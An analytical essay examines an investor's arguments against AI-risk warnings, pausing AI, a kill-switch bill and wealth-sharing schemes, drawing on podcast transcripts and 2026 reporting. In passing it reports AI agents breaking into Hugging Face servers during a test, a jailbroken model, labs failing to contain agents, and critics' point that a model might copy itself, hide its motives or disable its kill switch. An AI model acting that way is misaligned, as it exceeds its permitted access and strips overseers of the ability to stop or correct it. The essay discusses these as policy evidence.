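Teare dislikes the campaigners but has said little on record about effective altruism. The fullest exchange is in the February 2025 transcript, where Keen asked whether he was an effective accelerationist. Teare didn't say yes, but described the term as the framing of the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel "against the philanthropists". When Keen suggested that both movements want a better world, Teare allowed that Keen might be right, as long as growth came first and the better life followed from it. He said the altruists wanted to get there "by good deeds as opposed to by economic progress".

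This is a real disagreement about how to help poor people, but it has little to do with existential risk. Someone can believe that growth does more good than charity and still fear a technology that might kill everyone. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that technology and scientific progress have "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up growth. Teare's view is close to this, but the foundation also thinks AI carries unprecedented risks.

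The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 gave Teare an obvious occasion to say more. The directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in effective altruism, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes. Keen's description of his episode with Teare calls the affair a "capitalism versus anti-capitalist fight", though it isn't clear whether Keen or Teare chose the phrase. "Anti-capitalist" would be an odd description of effective altruism, which relies on technology fortunes and has paid for research at AI companies. This part of Teare's critique is thin, and his case barely depends on it.

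### Why Americans distrust AI

In April 2026 Teare blamed the fear of AI on a media-driven frenzy that chief executives were feeding. He said Americans were ready to believe it because they had good reason to be gloomy about the economy. He cited Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, for the claim that Americans trust AI the least. He said people in China trust it more because economic progress has made them optimistic.

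Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The AI Index for 2025 has the same figures, but it puts the Netherlands lower, at 36%, and Canada one point above the United States. Teare was speaking a year later and rankings change, but the American attitude doesn't look exceptional. The pollsters also asked people to weigh benefits against harms, which isn't quite the same as asking about trust.

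Teare's economic explanation may be right, but a comparison with China can't establish it. China has both faster growth and a government that controls the press, and either could explain its optimism. If Americans are gloomy for good economic reasons, as Teare says, those reasons could explain much of their distrust without a media frenzy.

By 10 May Teare had more or less dropped his talk of a frenzy. He and Keen discussed Weiss-Blatt's review of ten studies, which found coverage of AI overwhelmingly negative. Teare now said the media reflect opinion rather than form it, and that negativity is a reasonable reaction to not knowing what will happen. If AI brings real benefits, he expects opinion to change and the media to follow. Keen attributed the mood to genuine uncertainty. Teare's May position is more plausible, but it weakens the claim about a campaign, because donors who pay for alarming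 coverage can't gain much if coverage only follows opinion.

### What a motive proves

An AI executive's warning that advanced AI is gravely dangerous is evidence only to the extent that the executive would be more likely to give it if it were true. Suppose a reader puts the chance of grave danger at one in ten before hearing the warning. If the executive would give it nine times in ten whether or not the danger was real, because it is good for business, the chance stays at one in ten. If the executive would give it nine times in ten when the danger is real but only three times in ten when it isn't, the odds triple, from 1:9 to 1:3, and the chance rises to one in four.

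If Teare is right about Amodei's motives, readers have a reason to ignore Amodei's warnings, but not to think AI is safer than they would have thought if he had said nothing. To support that further conclusion, Teare would have to show that executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and he hasn't tried to.

The argument is also weaker against people with no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Fortune reports that he had once believed general AI was decades away but came to expect it sooner. Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), written while he worked at OpenAI, he worried that training would reward what is easy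 to measure rather than what people want. He has continued to give warnings since leaving the company. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* names others, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticise the company.

These people do have some interests at stake. Raising the alarm brings attention and invitations to speak, and the research centre that Christiano founded has taken money from Open Philanthropy, so Weiss-Blatt could place him on her map. But it would be hard to explain Hinton's warning as an attempt to build a regulatory moat. Hinton's independence doesn't make him right, though, since Newport also has no AI company to promote and isn't afraid of superintelligence.

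Investors and companies that play down the danger also have interests to protect. Sacks has a venture capital firm and has long argued for leaving the industry unregulated. Google and Meta started a Californian political fund with $10 million in January 2026, and Meta had just spent $6.4 million in two months on advertisements for data centres. Teare's own company depends on the value of private technology firms. Most of these people and companies would probably call AI safe enough even if it weren't, so their reassurance should be discounted as much as Teare discounts Amodei's alarm.

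## History and economic growth: the case against pausing AI and the promise of abundance

Teare wouldn't support pausing AI even in response to a warning he thought was sincere. He thinks nobody can stop AI, and that stopping it would be a mistake because people's lives improve through economic growth. These claims need different evidence, since whether a pause can be arranged doesn't determine whether it would do good.

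### King Canute and the six-month pause

The open letter of March 2023 asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Keen billed an episode with Teare as a discussion of the "absurdity" of trying to do this. In April and May, Teare compared the attempt to that of the medieval King Canute, who in the popular story ordered the tide to turn back.

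He was right that the companies wouldn't stop, even though more than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September (The Guardian, 2023). But Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among technology companies. In such a race, each company might be willing to stop if its rivals did, but would lose by stopping alone. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, had objected that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have this effect, mostly holding back OpenAI while its competitors caught up.

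Companies can agree to pause AI development, and governments can enforce such agreements. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers largely complied until they had worked out safety rules the next year. This shows that people have held back a technology on purpose before, but those biologists were few and had little money at stake, so it is weak evidence of how an AI pause would go.

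Events in 2026 also made the Canute comparison harder to defend. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. Schneier reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut the model off for everyone. In August, Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

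Neither halt lasted, and neither bound a Chinese laboratory. Before the end of June, the administration was rolling back part of its ban, according to headlines collected in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #38*. But Teare himself complained that month, in a line Keen quotes, that the government was behaving as if it owned "the door, the guest list, the schedule, and the product roadmap". A government with that much control over the schedule can delay a release. Only a narrower version of the Canute argument is still plausible, which is that nobody has found a way to stop all the leading developers at once, or for long.

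### What a delay would cost

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI by July 2026, said that a new model earns its best margins in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay leaves a lab less time to recover its spending (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is a serious problem for a company that has to wait alone, but if all the companies waited together, none would lose those months to a rival.

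The cost to everyone else is a better test of whether a pause would be wrong, and we can estimate it roughly from Teare's forecast. He expects AI to add $20 trillion to annual world output by 2035. If a six-month pause delayed that gain by six months, the world would lose about $10 trillion. World output is now above $110 trillion a year, so fifty years of output without growth would total at least $5,500 trillion. On these figures, a pause would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, even if we counted only the lost output and not the lives. Discounting future output would raise that threshold somewhat.

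Nobody knows whether a pause would reduce the chance by that much. A pause might even increase it, if less careful developers caught up or if companies stockpiled chips and then made a sudden leap. Timing probably matters too. One commenter on a later proposal had thought of slowing down as slightly delaying a roller coaster, but changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up safety researchers. A six-month pause now might allow far more safety research than a year-long one would have in the days of GPT-2. Teare can dismiss all this only because he puts the danger at zero, which his case for growth can't establish.

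### The Vance speech

JD Vance's Paris speech, which Teare praised in February 2025, was mostly about the downsides of caution. Vance told the summit that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry.

Teare's praise had limits. He thought Vance wanted Europe to open up so American companies could sell there, and he doubted any European company could compete. Keen read out a criticism by the investor Albert Wenger, who had accused those praising the speech of mistaking jingoism for leadership. Teare agreed, calling the American framing "entirely jingoistic", whereas AI was "entirely global and humanistic". He still liked the optimism and what it might do for Europe.

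To show that Europe needed it, Teare compared GDP per head, which Keen's transcript gives as $35,000 a year in Europe and $85,000 in the United States. The gap in living standards is smaller than that, because many prices are lower in Europe and Europeans work fewer hours. Teare also said the trouble went back a decade, so the EU's AI Act, which only began to apply in the month he was speaking, can't have caused the gap. He might fairly reply that the Act belongs to an older habit of regulating first, and that American companies really were holding products back.

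Keen says the EU dropped a planned AI liability directive soon after the speech, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. Teare sensibly did not give Vance all the credit, attributing the changes to a wider shift in mood. That mood did not last. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, came into force in January 2026. The Next Web reported that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Neither law is a pause, and development has continued under both, though it is too early to tell what the European powers will cost.

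### The kill-switch bill

Teare, who is suspicious of regulation, attacked a bill in July 2026. Keen reports that Teare believed Anthropic and OpenAI were backing it to set their dominance "in stone".

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users and shut the system down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the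 company $20 million a day.

These thresholds would leave most small competitors alone, so it is hard to see the bill as a barrier against them. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists campaign groups such as ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation as supporters, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies may have supported the bill elsewhere, but the announcement doesn't show that they wanted it for their own benefit. Teare would have a stronger argument if he cited the clause that requires the Secretary to update the definitions every year. A later administration could use that clause to bring in smaller companies, although it would have to consider the burden on them.

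The bill also has a gap that neither Teare nor its sponsors seem to have noticed. Its emergency power may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. The power covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A court might decide that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of any test, but the wording leaves room for doubt.

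Other critics doubt that an AI kill switch would help. Semafor points out that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch itself would be the danger. Teare's objection is about markets and the slowness of government, and doesn't depend on either of these points.

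Mark Beall, who runs one of the campaign groups behind the bill, answered the usual complaint about growth by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". A developer who can reliably stop an AI agent can sell it to hospitals and banks that would otherwise refuse it. Kahn similarly argues that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Airlines are an example, since few people would fly if crashes were common and nobody investigated them. Some safety rules may still cost more than they return, but Teare can't assume that a rule slows growth just because a company has to spend time complying with it.

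### From a pause to a way of slowing down

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, because competition prevents any one company or country from doing so alone. They weren't asking for a pause, or even for a slowdown yet.

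This answers the practical half of the Canute argument better than the 2023 letter did, because it accepts that nobody could organise a pause at present and asks for the means to organise one. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ball also signed, a month after describing the harms of delay. An early count put the signatories at only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their support doesn't show that the industry's workforce as a whole wants a way to pause.

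Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants developers to stop. He thought the letter too mild and asked what use security measures would be against a self-improving superintelligence. Teare wants developers to carry on, but he used much the same reasoning in September, when he argued that half-measures make no sense if the danger is real.

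The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed at the end of November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. A laboratory might still break a limit it had agreed to if a rival were close behind. But Teare's forecast now has to cover more than the failure of one open letter. He also has to expect that companies and governments will never create a shared means of slowing AI, even though the companies say they want one and the governments have already halted one model.

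### Growth, abundance and the end of compulsory work

Teare argues that innovation raises output, that higher output improves people's lives, and that automation will eventually make necessities so cheap that nobody needs a job to get them. He calls this abundance. In Keen's words, he sees AI as "a glorious combination of the Enlightenment and the industrial revolution". He had already described a future without compulsory work in 2023, so he didn't add the idea later to soften the news about jobs.

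Output and welfare are strongly linked over long periods. People in rich countries live longer, and fewer of their children die. The link is less reliable over a single working life. By many historians' estimates, British output grew for decades in the early industrial revolution before ordinary wages caught up, so someone who lost a trade in 1810 might not have lived to see the benefit. Teare's view that progress has been broadly linear for two hundred years can be true of the whole period without being true of every working life within it.

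Keen also objects to the society of abundance that Teare envisions. Teare thinks most people do jobs they don't love to afford the things they do love. Keen answers that most people have no hobbies and like having a job. When Teare described a society where everyone is fed and warm and government has nearly faded away, Keen said it sounded "incredibly boring". That objection is a matter of taste, and people who like working could presumably continue. Keen's point about jobs is more serious, because a job also gives a worker some bargaining power, and a person who lives on payments from the state or a company has less.

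Teare has also not settled on which jobs will last. In the spring of 2026, he read an article on the future of work as placing teachers, nurses and craft brewers among the durable jobs (Keen, *Adulting*). By 6 June, he was naming teachers as a profession that AI would decimate (Keen, 2026, *D-Day for AI?*).

### The $400 trillion sum

In an undated episode, Keen asked Teare about the $3 trillion going into AI. Teare expects AI to have added $20 trillion to world GDP by 2035. He multiplies that by 20, a multiple investors might use to value a company, and gets $400 trillion of company value, which makes the $3 trillion look small.

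The multiple is on the wrong number. Investors who pay 20 times earnings are paying for profit, and GDP also includes wages and much else that shareholders never receive. If profits were, say, 10% to 25% of the added output, they would come to $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year. The same multiple then gives:

| Share of the added GDP that becomes profit | Annual profit | Company value at 20 times profit |
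|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 25% | $5 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 100% (Teare's sum) | $20 trillion | $400 trillion |

Even $40 trillion is more than 13 times the investment, so the correction doesn't make the spending foolish. But a buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay only about $15 trillion today for $40 trillion of value arriving in ten years. Much of the profit would also go to companies that use AI rather than to those that paid for the data centres. The whole calculation depends on the $20 trillion figure, which is a forecast.

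Teare also forecasts that growth will reach 20% a year, which doesn't fit with his forecast of an extra $20 trillion. At that rate, a $110 trillion economy would become about six times as large in ten years, adding more than $550 trillion. He may mean that growth will reach 20% only at the end of the period, or only in some places.

He also argues that individual companies can fail without the whole system failing, because trained models keep their value. He compares the models to the Channel Tunnel, which went through a financial collapse and later thrived. The tunnel is a good example of the public gaining while the original shareholders lose most of their money. But it's a poor match for a model, because people can use a tunnel for a century and, by Ball's account, a model stops being the best available within months.

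### Who would own it

Teare does accept one large risk, that AI's gains will not be widely shared. In Keen's *Everything Is Possible, Nothing Is Inevitable*, Teare describes a fork between a feudal future, in which a few people own everything, and one in which everyone prospers. He thinks the gains in productivity are inevitable, but that nothing in the technology will distribute them, and that at present they go to companies such as OpenAI and Google. Keen replies that there is no fork, since inequality is already growing, and that new technologies have always created new kinds of scarcity. He was especially unimpressed by Teare's hopeful example of Worldcoin, Altman's scheme to give people cryptocurrency in return for iris scans.

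One of Teare's remedies is a tax of up to 98% on the profits of automated production, but he hasn't reconciled it with his investment calculation. If shareholders kept 2% of the profits, the $40 trillion to $100 trillion in the table would shrink to between $0.8 trillion and $2 trillion, less than the $3 trillion they put in. Investors who expected the tax would not have built the data centres. Teare could reserve the top rate for very large profits, or introduce it after investors had earned a return, but he would then need a government strong enough to impose it on the richest companies in the world.

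By July 2026, Teare preferred shared ownership of AI companies. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, in Keen, he argues that because these companies draw on the whole of human experience, charging people for intelligence is like bottling the world's water and selling it back to them. He approves of private companies selling intelligence, but he wants every important AI company to put some of its shares into a Human Wealth Fund for all citizens, modeled on Norway's.

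Norway's fund is a success. *HIGHLIGHTS*, from the fund's manager, NBIM, describes how the country turned oil revenues into $2 trillion of savings. But Norway's government controlled the oil and taxed the companies that pumped it, while Teare's fund does not yet have a claim on anything. Norway also has a small population. If American AI companies were worth $40 trillion to $100 trillion and gave the fund 5% of their shares, it would hold $2 trillion to $5 trillion. Paying out 3% a year, roughly what Norway's spending rule allows, it would give each American about $180 to $440 annually. Half the shares would bring ten times as much, still not enough to live on unless prices fall as far as Teare hopes. Keen doubts the fund would exist, because the men who would have to set it up can hardly bear to speak to each other.

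In June Teare had proposed an "Institute of the Future", where everyone from Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren to Musk and Altman would work out a plan. His model was ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, a field he knows from RealNames. But ICANN's job is mostly technical, and nearly everyone gains from having a single system because two websites can't share one address. Dividing the proceeds of AI is different because more for one side means less for another. Keen called the idea technocracy and said he would rather have new political parties. Wenger, whose criticism of the Vance speech Teare had accepted, also wants abundance, but he writes on his blog, Continuations, that it won't come from small policy changes or from "praying to the machine gods".

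All these remedies require governments to take more from AI companies than a six-month pause would. A state that can collect 98% of a company's profits, or a large part of its shares, can surely make it wait half a year. Governments too slow and divided to enforce a pause are unlikely to collect such a tax. Teare told Keen in June that "Government has no plan", and in August that government should let AI eliminate jobs. But the good outcome he describes requires a far more capable state than the pause he thinks impossible.

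### Are past technologies a guide?

Teare's confidence comes partly from having seen a panic before. He says that when he opened his internet café in 1994, the BBC wanted to ask him only about online pornography. Keen's notes to the May episode add the example of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned half a century ago that a growing population would soon use up the planet's resources, and was badly wrong. Keen concludes that forecasters are generally unreliable, which counts against predictions of abundance as much as predictions of doom.

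A record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence about extinction than about other disasters. Survivors of a famine can look back and learn from it, but an extinction would leave no survivors, so anyone who checks the record will find that every earlier prophecy of human extinction was false. The record does show that people exaggerate dangers, which is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it can't show that a new kind of danger is absent.

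The BBC's question wasn't foolish either, because pornography did spread across the internet. In 2025, about thirty years after the café opened, Britain began requiring sites that carry it to check their users' ages. The delay did harm, but Parliament could still act. Most of the technologies Teare has in mind allowed late correction because they stayed where people put them while people argued about them. AI agents have not always done so. LawAI (2026) notes that within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain them. People dealt with those failures afterwards, as they did with the internet's. The case for preparing a pause in advance is that people might not have time to do the same with a more capable system.
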